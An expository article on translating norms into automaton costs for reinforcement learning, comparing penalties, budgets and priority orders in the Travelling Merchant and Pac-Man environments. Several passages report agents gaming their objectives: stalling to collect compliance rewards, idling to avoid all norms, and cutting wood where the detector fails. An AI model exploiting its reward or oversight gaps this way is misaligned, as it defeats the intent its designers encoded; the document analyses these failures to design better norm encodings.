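# Encoding obligations, permissions and contrary-to-duty norms as automaton costs

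## Norms, automata and cost budgets

A normative system is a set of norms (obligations, prohibitions and permissions) that apply together, along with any rules for settling conflicts between them. Traffic law and a hospital's visiting rules are examples. Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, the *agent*, acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and gradually comes to favour the actions that lead to higher totals. Norms are sentences about what ought to happen, but the learning algorithm accepts only numbers, so getting such an agent to respect norms requires translating them into numbers.

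One approach is to run a finite automaton, a small abstract machine, alongside the agent for each norm. The automaton follows the sequence of events and registers a cost whenever the agent breaks the norm. Another approach is to write the norms in a logic of obligations and have a theorem prover work out, step by step, which actions would break one of them. Both methods turn violations into numbers, but the designer still has to choose how to use them. One option is a budget, under which the agent may act freely as long as its expected total cost stays below a limit.

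### Obligations, prohibitions and permissions

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and related ideas. The notation O(p|q) means "p is obligatory when q holds", and O(p) is an unconditional obligation. The duty to stop at a red light is O(stop|red_light). F(p|q), which prohibits p when q holds, is shorthand for O(¬p|q), where ¬ means "not". The ban on drinking while driving is F(drink|driving). Both examples come from Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They define a state as violating O(p|q) if q is true in it and p is not. A sequence of states complies with the obligation if it contains no such state.

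Permissions can be weak or strong. Something is weakly permitted if nothing forbids it. A strong permission is an explicit rule that makes an exception to a prohibition or an obligation. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a rule that forbids c when a holds. If a does not hold and no other rule forbids c, then c is weakly permitted. A second rule explicitly permits c when b holds. If a and b both hold, this permission blocks the prohibition, and c is strongly permitted. An agent cannot violate either kind of permission, because being permitted to do c does not oblige it to do c.

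Many normative systems also contain *constitutive norms*, which have the form "X counts as Y in context C". In an example from *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), taking an item from a shop and leaving without paying counts as stealing, unless the person is the shop's manager. A robot's sensors can detect the item and the door, but a rule against theft applies to what they detect only through a constitutive norm.

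Norms resemble engineering constraints, such as the maximum angle to which a robot's arm may bend. The main difference, according to *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023), is that norms typically allow for violations. A norm describes ideal conduct, which may differ from actual conduct, and it stays in force after someone breaks it. A driver who has run one red light must still stop at the next. One norm can also override another, as when an ambulance is permitted to run a red light.

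A violation can create new duties. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a plain-language article by researchers in the field, gives the example of a car that should keep ten metres from the vehicles in front and behind. If the vehicle behind comes closer than that, the driver should slow down to open up more space ahead. This duty is a *contrary-to-duty obligation* because it applies only once the ten-metre rule has been broken. Compensation is a related device in law. Governatori (2014) points out in *Thou Shalt is not You Will* that conduct that breaks a rule and then makes up for it can still count as legal, though it is less ideal than conduct that never broke the rule. A yes-or-no constraint cannot represent this intermediate status between full compliance and illegality.

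### Decision processes and policies

Researchers model the agent's surroundings as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action moves the agent from one state to another, and a reward R(s,a) for taking action a in state s. In one of Alcaraz's small examples, an action leaves the agent in the same state 95 percent of the time and moves it to a new one 5 percent of the time. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

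A *labelled* MDP adds a labelling function, which assigns to each situation the set of basic propositions, such as at_tree or red_light, that are true in it. Some definitions label only states. This is awkward for norms because they often forbid or require an action, and the label red_light does not show whether the driver stopped. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) therefore labels pairs of states and actions.

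A *policy*, written π, is a rule that picks an action in every state. Its value is the expected *discounted return*,

E[ R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + … ],

where E stands for the average over chance events and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 35 to the value of a policy today.

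The experiments on norms mostly use an algorithm called Q-learning, which needs no prior model of the environment. It keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. When the agent moves from s to a new state s′, the algorithm corrects the estimate:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[ R(s,a) + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ].

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Once the estimates converge, the agent picks the action with the highest Q in each state.

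### Temporal formulas and automata

A run of the agent leaves behind a *trace*, a finite sequence of sets of true propositions, one set per step. Linear temporal logic over finite traces, LTLf for short, is a language for stating conditions on such sequences. It has the usual "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), plus a few operators for time:

- ◦φ: φ is true at the next step.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ becomes true at some step, and φ is true at every step before that.
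- ◇φ ("eventually"): φ is true now or at some later step.
- □φ ("always"): φ is true now and at every later step.
- φ R ψ ("release"): ψ stays true up to and including the step at which φ first becomes true, or to the end of the trace if φ never does.

No formula of this language can by itself represent an obligation. In their 2022 paper on safe reinforcement learning, Neufeld and colleagues prove this for ordinary linear temporal logic, which has the same operators but infinite traces. Suppose a formula represented O(p|q) and was true of exactly the traces that comply with it. Its negation would then represent the permission "p is not obligatory when q". Every trace complies with a permission, because nobody can violate one. A trace that complied with the obligation would therefore make both the formula and its negation true, which is impossible.

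A formula can pick out the traces that comply with a norm. For O(p|q), the *compliance specification* is □(q → p), "at every step, if q then p". Its negation is the *violation specification* ◇(q ∧ ¬p), "at some step, q without p". These formulas describe only the behaviour that complies with or violates the norm, and do not express the norm itself.

A *deterministic finite automaton* can check such a formula. It has a finite set of states, one of them initial and some of them final, and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input. Every LTLf formula has an automaton that ends in a final state on exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. In the worst case, the automaton's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but Neufeld and colleagues report that it remains manageable for most norms.

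A ban on cutting wood, F(extract|at_tree), has the violation specification ◇(at_tree ∧ extract), which needs an automaton with two states. The automaton starts in q₀ and stays there until at_tree and extract are true at the same step. It then moves to the final state q₁ and stays there whatever the later input, because ◇ requires the condition to hold only once. The table shows its run on a five-step trace.

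| Step | True propositions | State after the step | State after the step, with reset | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at_rock, extract | q₀ | q₀ | no |
| 2 | at_tree, east | q₀ | q₀ | no |
| 3 | at_tree, extract | q₁ | q₁, then back to q₀ | yes |
| 4 | at_danger, attack, fight | q₁ | q₀ | no |
| 5 | at_tree, extract | q₁ | q₁, then back to q₀ | yes |

The agent violates the norm at steps 3 and 5. If every step that ends in q₁ incurs a cost, the plain automaton assigns a cost three times, including at step 4, when the agent is fighting bandits and doesn't cut anything. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) fixes this by returning the automaton to its initial state after each violation of this simple kind. With the reset, the automaton assigns one cost per violation.

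The wood ban needs no memory, since the current step is enough to detect a violation. Deadlines are harder because they depend on earlier steps. If a merchant who leaves home must visit the market before sundown, detecting a violation at sundown requires knowing whether the visit took place, and the merchant's present position may not show this. An ordinary MDP cannot assign a cost to such a violation, because its rewards depend only on the present state and action.

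The *product MDP* solves the problem by including the automata's current states in the agent's state. A product state is a list (q₁, …, q_N, s), where s is the state of the environment and each qᵢ is the state of the automaton for norm i. When the agent acts, the environment moves with its usual probabilities, and each automaton moves according to its transition table. The present state now includes the relevant history, so Q-learning works as before. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) used LTLf formulas in this way to shape what an agent learns. The drawback is a larger state space. Combining a 100-state environment with three two-state automata gives a product of up to 800 states.

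### Penalty, budget or priority order

In the product MDP each norm has a cost function cᵢ, equal to 1 on a step that takes automaton i into a final state and to 0 on every other step. A *constrained Markov decision process* uses such costs as follows. Among all policies, find the one that will

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ,aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ,aₜ) ] ≤ dᵢ for every i.

The goal is to maximize discounted reward while keeping the expected discounted sum of each cost at or below its budget dᵢ. If step 1 of the trace above counts as time 0 and γ is 0.9, the two violations cost 0.81 and about 0.66, for a total of about 1.47. A policy that always produced this trace would therefore fit a budget of 1.5.

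Designers commonly use the same costs in two other ways. One is to subtract a *penalty* from the reward, so that the agent maximises the expected discounted sum of R − r₁c₁ − … − r_N c_N, where the penalty weight rᵢ is the amount subtracted for one violation of norm i. The other is to impose a *priority order*, also called a lexicographic order. The agent then considers only the policies that violate the most important norm least, then among those only the ones that violate the next norm least, and so on. It uses the reward to choose among the policies that remain.

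A penalty weight, a violation budget and a priority order can lead to different choices of policy. In an invented example, a merchant has three policies: a cautious one that earns 100 with no violations, a middling one that earns 130 with one, and a greedy one that earns 150 with two. The greedy policy is best with a penalty weight of 10 per violation, the middling one with 25, and the cautious one with 40. A budget of one violation selects the middling policy, and a priority order that puts the norm above the reward selects the cautious one.

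If every price at the market doubles, the policies earn 200, 260 and 300, and the penalty weight of 25 selects the greedy policy instead of the middling one. The budget and the priority order give the same answers as before. A penalty in effect lets an agent trade violations for earnings, and it deters only while it is high compared with what a violation brings in. Alcaraz objects to this kind of trade in principle, arguing that compliance with a norm is an obligation and not "a negotiable preference".

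If every available route breaks the norm at least once, no policy can meet a budget of zero, but there is still a best policy under a penalty or a priority order.

Experiments with norms have mostly used penalties and priority orders. In 2024 Neufeld and colleagues chose penalty weights by trial and error, and in 2025 they computed the weights that reproduce a given ranking of the norms. The closest method to a budget is a selection rule that Alcaraz describes, from earlier work by Neufeld. The agent learns a separate estimate of the violations that will follow from each action, discards the actions whose estimate exceeds a threshold, and takes the most rewarding of the rest. If no action passes, it chooses from those with the fewest expected violations. The threshold therefore applies to each choice of action separately and can be exceeded when no action meets it, whereas the budget of a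 constrained MDP is a hard limit on the policy as a whole.

### The Merchant and Pac-Man

Most of this work uses two games as test environments. In the Travelling Merchant, which Neufeld and colleagues introduced in 2022, the agent crosses a map of cells from its home to a market on the far side and can gather wood from trees and ore from rocks. Bandits attack in some cells, called dangerous areas. The merchant can end an attack by fighting or by handing over its goods with the action *unload*. It can also try to escape, but the experimenters fixed the chance of failure at 100 percent. The merchant may not return directly to the cell it has just left. It earns rewards for gathering resources and for delivering them to the market, and in later versions it loses points for unloading anywhere else. In a small map for hand calculation, Neufeld and colleagues set the rewards at 50 points for each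 resource extracted and 100 for each one sold.

The original game had separate actions for felling a tree (*extract*) and taking the wood (*pickup*). Later versions merge them into *extract*, so a ban on gathering wood applies to different actions in different papers.

With no norms in force, the trained merchant takes the route with the most resources and fights its way through the dangerous areas. The norms added next restrict this behavior by requiring the merchant to stay out of dangerous areas, surrender its goods if attacked there, leave the trees alone, and reach the market before sundown. Some violations are unavoidable because every road to the market runs through one dangerous area. A second dangerous area lies on a richer route, which the merchant can avoid.

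The other environment is a version of the arcade game Pac-Man with a maze of 20 by 11 cells, 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, that wander at random. At each step Pac-Man moves in one of four directions or stops. He earns 10 points for each pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 point for each move. A collision with a ghost ends the game and deducts 500 points. Two power pellets frighten the ghosts for a while, and Pac-Man earns 200 points for each ghost he eats during that time.

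*Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018) used Pac-Man as a moral test by treating eating ghosts as undesirable, a constraint the agent had to learn from examples. Later work states the rule explicitly. "Vegan" Pac-Man must not eat any ghost, while for "vegetarian" Pac-Man the ban covers only the blue one. Other variants add permissions that take effect after a first violation, or require Pac-Man, if it does eat a ghost, to stand still while doing so.

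The vegan rule, which forbids eating ghosts, lowers the highest possible score from 2,170 to 1,370 in the Pac-Man paper by Neufeld and colleagues, because the agent gives up four ghosts worth 200 points each. Over 1,000 games, an agent that had learned to hunt ghosts averaged 1,608 points and ate 1.74 ghosts per game. An agent whose training did not distinguish frightened ghosts from dangerous ones avoided both and averaged 1,208 points. Here too, the agent sometimes cannot avoid breaking the rule, for instance when it is in a corridor with a frightened ghost closing in from each side.

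A method that only counts violations cannot distinguish forced violations from avoidable ones. Suppose each entry into a dangerous area costs 1. A merchant who goes through danger once because no other road leads to the market has a total cost of 1, before discounting. On a different map that has a safe road, a merchant who goes through danger once to reach a richer supply of ore has the same total. Most people would blame only the second merchant, but a budget of 1 allows both.

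## Charging for violated obligations and prohibitions

To charge for a violation, an automaton needs a formula that becomes true exactly when the violation occurs. Logicians have disagreed about whether temporal logic can express such formulas for realistic norms.

### Can temporal logic express norms?

Governatori's *Thou Shalt is not You Will* argues that it may not be able to. The argument uses a fictional privacy act, modelled on Australian law, with three sections:

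1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before looking at it is a defence against the charge of collecting it.
3. Nobody may collect medical information without permission to collect personal information.

Suppose a company with no court order collects personal and medical data on Monday and destroys the personal data, unread, on Tuesday. Destroying the personal data excuses collecting it. But the company never had permission to collect personal data, so collecting the medical data was illegal, and nothing in the act excuses that. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all agreed.

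The problem starts with the translation into temporal logic. Let A stand for collecting personal information and D for collecting medical information. Governatori writes the prohibition of A as □¬A, "A never happens". Deontic logic usually treats a permission as the absence of a prohibition, so the permission of A becomes ¬□¬A, which is equivalent to ◇A, "A happens at some point". The third section of the act becomes two formulas, □¬A → □¬D (if A is forbidden, so is D) and ◇A → ◇D (if A is permitted, so is D). The company's conduct satisfies both. The first is true regardless of D, because the company collected personal information and □¬A is therefore false. The second is true because A and D both happen. The formulas for the rest of the act are also true, so the company counts as compliant.

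Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the translation is at fault, because "permitted" does not mean "will eventually happen". They do not translate the deontic words at all and describe the conduct instead. With B for destroying the personal data and C for a court order, a run violates the act exactly when it satisfies

◇(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬◇B))).

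The formula is true if, at some step without a court order, someone collects medical information, or collects personal information and never destroys it. The company's conduct on Monday makes it true. Two more formulas describe the runs that comply fully and the runs that comply weakly, meaning that they make up for every illegal collection of personal data. Every possible run satisfies exactly one of the three formulas.

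Governatori had conceded that the example defeats only one way of translating the act. He had also anticipated replies of this kind, objecting that anyone who can list the violating runs has already done the legal reasoning by hand. This objection applies to the formula above, which does not mention permission. Its writer had to work out beforehand that collecting medical data is illegal without a court order. If parliament amended the act to let hospitals collect personal data, the third section would automatically extend that permission to medical data, but someone would have to rewrite the formula. In 2022 Neufeld and colleagues automated part of this work with a theorem prover that checks every combination of labels, determines which ones violate a norm, and builds the formula. The running time is exponential in the number of labels, but the program only has to run once, before training.

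Their proof that no temporal formula can stand for "obligatory" explains why the two sides could both be right. The contradiction in the proof comes from reading the formula's negation as a permission. It does not arise for descriptions of conduct, because the negation of a compliance specification describes only the traces that violate it, not what is permitted.

However, a description of compliant conduct does not show whether an obligation ever applied. The formula □(red_light → stop) is true of a driver who stops at every red light and of a driver in a town with no traffic lights. The difference would not matter to a court, since neither driver has done anything wrong, but it matters when a learning agent earns a reward for making the formula true.

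### Rewarding compliance

De Giacomo and colleagues named their *restraining bolt* after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. It is a list of pairs (φᵢ, rᵢ), where φᵢ is a temporal formula and rᵢ is a reward. An automaton for each formula runs alongside the agent, and every step that takes automaton i into a final state adds rᵢ to the agent's ordinary reward.

The agent and the bolt can have separate sensors. In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party, and the bolt's formula requires exactly one drink and one snack per guest and no alcohol for minors. The robot detects where people and objects are, while the bolt detects the guests' ages and what each has received. The robot gets the bolt's information only through the automaton's current state. In another experiment, the formula required an agent playing the video game Breakout to clear columns of bricks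 from left to right, and the agent learned to do so. Both formulas describe tasks that the agent completes by acting.

By contrast, a conditional prohibition such as □(at_tree → ¬extract) is already true at the first step, so its automaton starts in a final state and stays there until the agent cuts wood. The bolt therefore gives a reward at every step until then, including the many steps when no tree is nearby and the norm does not apply. When Neufeld and colleagues tried this in 2024, their agents prolonged their episodes to collect more rewards and got stuck in cycles.

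They illustrate the problem on their small map for hand calculation, where an extraction earns 50 points and a sale 100. The merchant starts in a dangerous area, with a rock and a tree on the way to the market, and γ is 0.9. Let r be the reward for each step on which the formula is true. The paper compares three policies:

| Policy | Discounted game rewards | Discounted payments from the bolt |
|---|---|---|
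| Obey: fight free, take the ore, leave the tree, sell the ore | 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ ≈ 75.37 | 6.51r |
| Cut: take and sell the wood as well | 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ ≈ 143.04 | 5.86r |
| Stall: try to escape 15 times, until injuries end the episode | −50γ¹⁵ ≈ −10.29 | 7.94r |

Cutting the wood earns 67.67 more points than obeying but 0.6561r less in rewards, so obeying is better only if r is above 103.14. Stalling earns 85.66 fewer points than obeying but 1.43r more in rewards, so obeying is better only if r is below 59.99. No value of r therefore makes obeying better than both alternatives.

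The calculation contains a mistake, though, that changes the result. It removes r only for the step on which the merchant cuts the wood (γ⁴ = 0.6561). By the bolt's definition, the merchant should also lose r on every later step, because an "always" formula that has become false stays false. Cutting then earns only 3.44r from the bolt, so obeying is better than cutting when r exceeds 22.01, and it is the best of the three policies when r is between 22.01 and 59.99. At r = 40, for example, obeying is worth about 336, stalling 307 and cutting 281.

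The range is less useful than it looks, because the merchant has a better option than any of these. If it can keep track of its injuries, it can fail to escape 14 times, fight its way out on the next step, and then obey as before. At r = 40 this is worth about 385. Each step of delay adds r immediately and multiplies the value of everything afterwards by 0.9. Delay is therefore better whenever r is more than a tenth of the value of obeying, or above 21.62. The same threshold would apply if the merchant could stall forever.

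So a reward high enough to protect the tree is slightly too high to prevent stalling. This result depends on the map. If extracting the wood earned 48 points instead of 50, any reward between 21.59 and 21.62 would work, and other maps could allow a much wider range. Even on this map, the paper's bounds do not prove that rewarding compliance must fail. But the reward still creates an incentive to delay, and the cycling agents responded to it.

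Runtime verification, the checking of programs while they run, has a stricter way to judge unfinished runs, which Alechina, Dastani and Logan describe in their survey for the journal issue *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018). An unfinished run satisfies a norm only if every possible continuation does, and violates it only if no continuation satisfies it. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive". For example, a merchant that has not yet cut any wood still could, so the verdict on its run is inconclusive. The restraining bolt treats the same run as complete and rewards it.

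De Giacomo and colleagues provide a way to delay the reward. A special proposition, *Done*, becomes true only at the end of an episode, and a formula that includes it yields its reward only then. On the small map, a single reward at the moment of sale makes obeying the best policy if the reward exceeds about 194, and stalling only postpones that reward. The incentive to comply should continue after a violation because the norm still applies, but a merchant that has cut one tree has lost the whole reward and has no reason to spare the next. Rewards that stop permanently after the first violation have the same defect.

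### Charging for violations

The *normative restraining bolt*, which Neufeld and colleagues introduced in the 2024 paper, reverses the scheme by pairing each violation specification ψᵢ with a negative reward −rᵢ. The agent maximises its ordinary reward minus rᵢ for every step that takes automaton i into a final state, and it earns nothing for norms that are not triggered.

On the small map, obeying is then worth 75.37, stalling −10.29, and cutting the wood 143.04 − 0.6561r, so obeying is the best policy for every r above 103.14. The paper's earlier calculation gave the same lower bound, which is correct here because the penalty applies to only one step. Stalling no longer gains anything, and each step of delay reduces the value of the journey by a tenth.

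Neufeld and colleagues connect the idea to a 1950s proposal in philosophical logic. *Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction* begins its history of the proposal with Herbert Bohnert, who read the command "do a" as short for "either you will do a or else s", where s is something unpleasant. Alan Ross Anderson turned this into a definition of obligation, in which "p is obligatory" means N(¬p → s), "necessarily, if p does not hold, then s holds". Smiley (1963), in *Relative necessity*, states the definition in terms of actions. An action is forbidden if doing it entails the sanction, and obligatory if not doing it entails the sanction.

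If s is an actual punishment, the definition has a problem, since many thieves are never caught but theft is still forbidden. Anderson's 1967 version uses a constant V, which stands for "the violation" or "the bad thing" (Lokhorst 2008, *Anderson's Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems*). This avoids the problem because an unpunished theft still makes V true.

In the normative restraining bolt, the automaton's final state corresponds to V, because it records that a violation has occurred, and the penalty weight corresponds to the sanction s. The record of violations can be used without the penalty weight, because a cost budget only adds up the violations and compares the total with a limit. Neither Anderson nor Neufeld and colleagues draw this conclusion, but it follows from how the automaton works.

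An agent can still have a reason to do nothing after the rewards are reversed. Neufeld and colleagues (2025) describe a merchant whose only norm is to stay out of dangerous areas, on a map where every road to the market passes through one. The merchant circles near its home until the episode times out and never does its job. Because it breaks no norm, no automaton registers a cost.

*NormGym* (2026), a test of whether agents can pick up norms through social interaction, found something similar with neural networks. Two types of network learned by deep Q-learning, with and without penalties of 20 points for breaking a norm and 5 for a collision. On a familiar layout, they completed the task in 100 and 98.3 percent of runs without penalties, but in only 10.7 and 16 percent with them. The share of runs that both completed the task and followed the norm rose only from 6.7 to 8 percent for one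 network and from 8.7 to 12.7 percent for the other. Frequent waiting may explain the drop in task completion. The experiment removed both penalties together, so it cannot show which one caused the drop. The agents also had to infer a hidden norm, whereas the merchant's state includes the automata, which makes the merchant's problem much easier.

### Deadlines

The wood ban is an *immediate* obligation (the papers call it "punctual"), because one step is enough to tell whether the agent has violated it. Obligations with deadlines extend over several steps and come in two kinds. A *maintenance* obligation requires the agent to keep α true from the moment β occurs until the deadline δ. For example, a driver must keep the headlights on from dusk until dawn. An *achievement* obligation, such as the merchant's duty to visit the market before sundown, requires the agent to make α true at least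 once between β and the deadline.

Neufeld and colleagues give each kind a violation specification:

- Immediate: ◇(β ∧ ¬α). At some step β is true and α is not.
- Maintenance: ◇(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)). At some step β is true, and from then on α fails before the deadline has passed.
- Achievement: ◇(β ∧ (¬α U δ)). At some step β is true, and from then on the deadline arrives before α has happened.

The table below lists the automata, derived by hand from the formulas. *Idle* is the initial state, *violated* is the final state, and *active* means the obligation is in force but not yet fulfilled or violated. The automaton stays in its current state on any input the table does not list.

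| Obligation | From | Input | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | idle | β ∧ ¬α | violated |
| Maintenance | idle | β ∧ α ∧ ¬δ | active |
| Maintenance | idle | β ∧ ¬α | violated |
| Maintenance | active | α ∧ δ | idle |
| Maintenance | active | ¬α | violated |
| Achievement | idle | β ∧ ¬α ∧ ¬δ | active |
| Achievement | idle | β ∧ δ | violated |
| Achievement | active | α ∧ ¬δ | idle |
| Achievement | active | δ | violated |

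For the merchant, β is at_home, α is at_market and δ is sundown. The automaton becomes active when the merchant is at home in daylight, and stays active while the merchant is on the road. If the merchant reaches the market before sundown, the automaton returns to idle and there is no cost. If the sun goes down first, the automaton moves to its final state.

Small choices in the formula decide borderline cases. If the merchant arrives at the same step as sundown, the last row of the table applies and the merchant is late. Under the convention in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, the merchant would be on time, because an obligation with a deadline is violated only if the agent still has not fulfilled it when the deadline arrives. Under both conventions, an episode that ends before sundown contains no violation, even if the merchant never left home.

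In the 2024 paper, this norm forms a normative system called "early", with a penalty of 50. After 5,000 training episodes, the merchant takes a shorter, less profitable route and reaches the market before sunset. This result shows that the construction can work for one deadline on one map, but not how the merchant would behave if chance delays made its arrival time uncertain. A penalty and a budget would be most likely to differ in that case. Ignoring discounting, a penalty of 50 would let the merchant risk being late whenever the longer route's extra reward exceeded 50 times the added probability of lateness. A budget of 0.1 would cap that probability at 10 percent regardless of the extra reward.

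### Repeated violations

Without a reset after each violation, the agent would incur the same penalties from then on whether or not it broke the norm again. Neufeld and colleagues note that on a map with two dangerous areas, a merchant forced through one would have no reason to avoid the other.

The automaton follows one of two reset rules after a violation. If the obligation was immediate or an achievement obligation, it returns to its initial state. If it was a maintenance obligation, it returns to the state just before the violation. A missed deadline is over once it has passed, but a driver who turns off the headlights at midnight is still obliged to have them on a minute later. Because the obligation is still active in the state before the violation, returning there lets the automaton register a cost at every step the headlights are off.

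Tracing the automaton by hand shows that the rule for maintenance obligations miscounts in two situations. Suppose dusk and dawn are each true for a single step, and a driver has the headlights off from dusk onwards. At dusk the automaton goes from idle to violated, and the reset sends it back to idle. Nothing activates it again, so the driver is charged once for a whole night without lights. A driver who has the lights on at dusk and turns them off a step later is charged for every remaining step of the night.

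The opposite error occurs at dawn. If the lights are off then, the automaton moves from active to violated and back to active, although the obligation has just expired, so the driver continues to incur costs during the day. Both errors disappear if the automaton registers the cost and then moves to the state it would have reached had α been true. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 case studies include a maintenance obligation, so the experiments could not have revealed the problem.

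### What the agent learns to minimise

In 2025 Neufeld and colleagues built the reset rules into the product MDP itself and treated each norm's cost cᵢ as a separate objective. The agent can then learn a separate Q-function for each norm alongside the one for its ordinary reward. They call a policy *maximally compliant* if, for every norm at once, no other policy has a better expected value from any state. Their theorem says that such a policy minimises

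E[ Σₜ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ,aₜ) ]

for each norm i. This is the expected discounted number of violations. The proof takes only a few lines. The learning algorithm maximises the expected sum of −cᵢ, and maximising the negative of a quantity is the same as minimising the quantity.

A constrained MDP compares the same expression with the budget dᵢ, so changing from penalties to budgets requires no new automata, labels or cost functions.

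The theorem guarantees a maximally compliant policy only if every state offers some action that is best for all the norms together. When norms conflict, there may be no such action, and the designer has to rank the norms. An arbitrary penalty doesn't guarantee a maximally compliant policy either, so Neufeld and colleagues compute the weights.

Discounting also matters more for norms than for rewards. With γ = 0.9, a violation at the start counts as 1, while two violations at step 20 together count as about 0.24. Minimising the discounted count therefore favours the two late violations over the single early one. Investors have reasons to prefer money now to money later, but a theft is no less serious in law because the thief waited. One remedy is to use a discount factor closer to 1 for the norms. With γ = 0.999, the two late violations count as about 1.96.

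Any miscounting by the automata also affects the theorem, because the theorem is strictly about the number of times an automaton reaches its final state. The driver who drives all night without lights has a count of one, so the theorem treats the whole night as one violation.

### How the state space grows

If the environment has |S| states and the automaton for norm i has nᵢ states, the product has |S| × n₁ × … × n_N states. With an environment of 100 states, ten immediate obligations with two states each and three deadlines with three states each, the product would have 2,764,800 states.

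Most of these combinations never occur, because the resets prevent an automaton from staying in its final state. The automaton for an immediate obligation is therefore always idle between steps and adds nothing to what the agent has to remember. An automaton for a deadline is either idle or active, so each deadline at most doubles the number of states in the agent's learning problem, and twenty deadlines could multiply it by about a million. The thirteen norms in the example leave at most 800 reachable states. Neufeld and colleagues also recommend working only with reachable combinations.

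### Labels and errors

What an automaton can detect depends on the labels it reads. The original restraining bolt labels only states, so when a norm concerns an action, it can flag compliant behavior and miss violations. In the examples of the 2022 paper on safe reinforcement learning, it counts a driver about to stop at a red light as a violator, but not a driver about to have a drink.

In 2022 Neufeld and colleagues tried to get around this by describing an action through the states before and after it. In their original game, felling a tree turns it into wood on the ground, so they described *extract* as being at a tree now and at wood on the next step. But a merchant who walks from a cell with a tree to a neighbouring cell that already has wood matches the same description, so a ban on felling trees also forbids that walk. From 2024 on, the automata read the action together with the state's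 labels, which removes the ambiguity.

Mistakes in the labels are harder to remove. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* notes that sanctions work only if the system can observe violations, as speeding fines depend on measuring how fast cars go. The automata have the same limitation. Suppose the penalty for cutting wood on the small map is 110, above the necessary 103.14, but the detector misses one felled tree in ten. The expected penalty is then 99, and cutting the wood becomes the best policy again. A budget would be off by the same proportion, so a limit of 0.9 on the measured count would permit one actual violation.

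An automaton treats any proposition missing from the labels as false, so a missing label can produce either a false violation or an undetected one. Alcaraz describes a norm that every fence must be white. If the sensors recognise a fence but not its white paint, the automaton registers a violation that did not happen. If they miss a red fence altogether, the automaton assigns no cost. For a prohibition such as the ban on drinking while driving, the automaton misses the violation if the sensors fail to detect the drinking or the driving.

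With deadlines, an error can have effects many steps later. If the sensors miss the merchant's visit to the market, the automaton stays active and registers a violation at sundown. Even a correct label can distort the count if its meaning does not fit the formula. In the merchant's world, sundown is true all night, not just at sunset. A merchant on the road at nightfall incurs one penalty. If the merchant is still at home, at_home and sundown are both true at every step of the night. The automaton resets each time, so the merchant incurs a new penalty at every step for missing a single deadline. A label that is true only at sunset would reduce these penalties to one.

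A designer who knows how often random errors occur can offset them by raising the penalty or tightening the budget. Systematic errors are worse, because a learning agent can exploit them. If the detector always fails in one corner of the forest, the agent will learn to cut wood there, where it earns the full reward without a penalty.

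## Permissions and exceptions

A permission cannot have a cost of its own. No trace can violate a permission, so its violation specification would have to be a formula that no trace satisfies. The automaton for such a formula never reaches a final state, so the cost would be zero at every step. A permission can therefore affect an agent's costs only by changing the costs that another norm imposes.

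*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) applies the same point to sequences of norms. In a sequence of obligations, such as "pay within seven days, or else pay 5 percent interest", violating the first obligation brings the next into force. Permissions work differently. In one of the paper's examples, a public employer may favour a disabled man for a job or, failing that, a woman. The permission to favour the woman takes effect if the law bars the man because of a mafia conviction, but not if the employer merely leaves the first permission unused.

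### Weak and strong permission

When Georg Henrik von Wright founded modern deontic logic in 1951, he treated "permitted" as meaning "not forbidden". This covers weak permission, but it fits poorly with a building-site sign that reads "No admittance. Authorised personnel only". The sign forbids entry but also permits some people to enter. By 1963 von Wright had distinguished weak from strong permission.

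Later writers disagreed about what the distinction means. According to Governatori and colleagues, the legal theorists Alf Ross and Norberto Bobbio held that permissions in law are exceptions to obligations. Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin replied that lawmakers issue only one kind of permission, and that "weak" and "strong" describe how a permission arises within a system of norms. Others saw no use in treating strong permissions as exceptions. Governatori and colleagues keep both kinds, because some permissions make sense only as departures from an existing prohibition, while others exist only because there is no prohibition. Their example of a departure is Australia's consumer credit law, which forbids anyone to engage in credit activities unless they hold a licence, with a civil penalty of 2,000 penalty units for violations.

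Weak permission usually needs no encoding of its own for an agent that learns from costs. If no norm forbids whistling, no automaton adds a cost for it. The exception is a weak permission that comes from an unresolved conflict. Suppose one rule bans vehicles from a park and another requires them to enter in an emergency, and nothing settles which rule is stronger. The logic of Governatori and colleagues then derives neither obligation, so an ambulance may enter or stay out. Two violation automata would instead impose a cost on the ambulance whether it entered or stayed out. Governatori (2025) still lists weak permission among the challenges for deontic argumentation, the study of how arguments about norms support and defeat one another.

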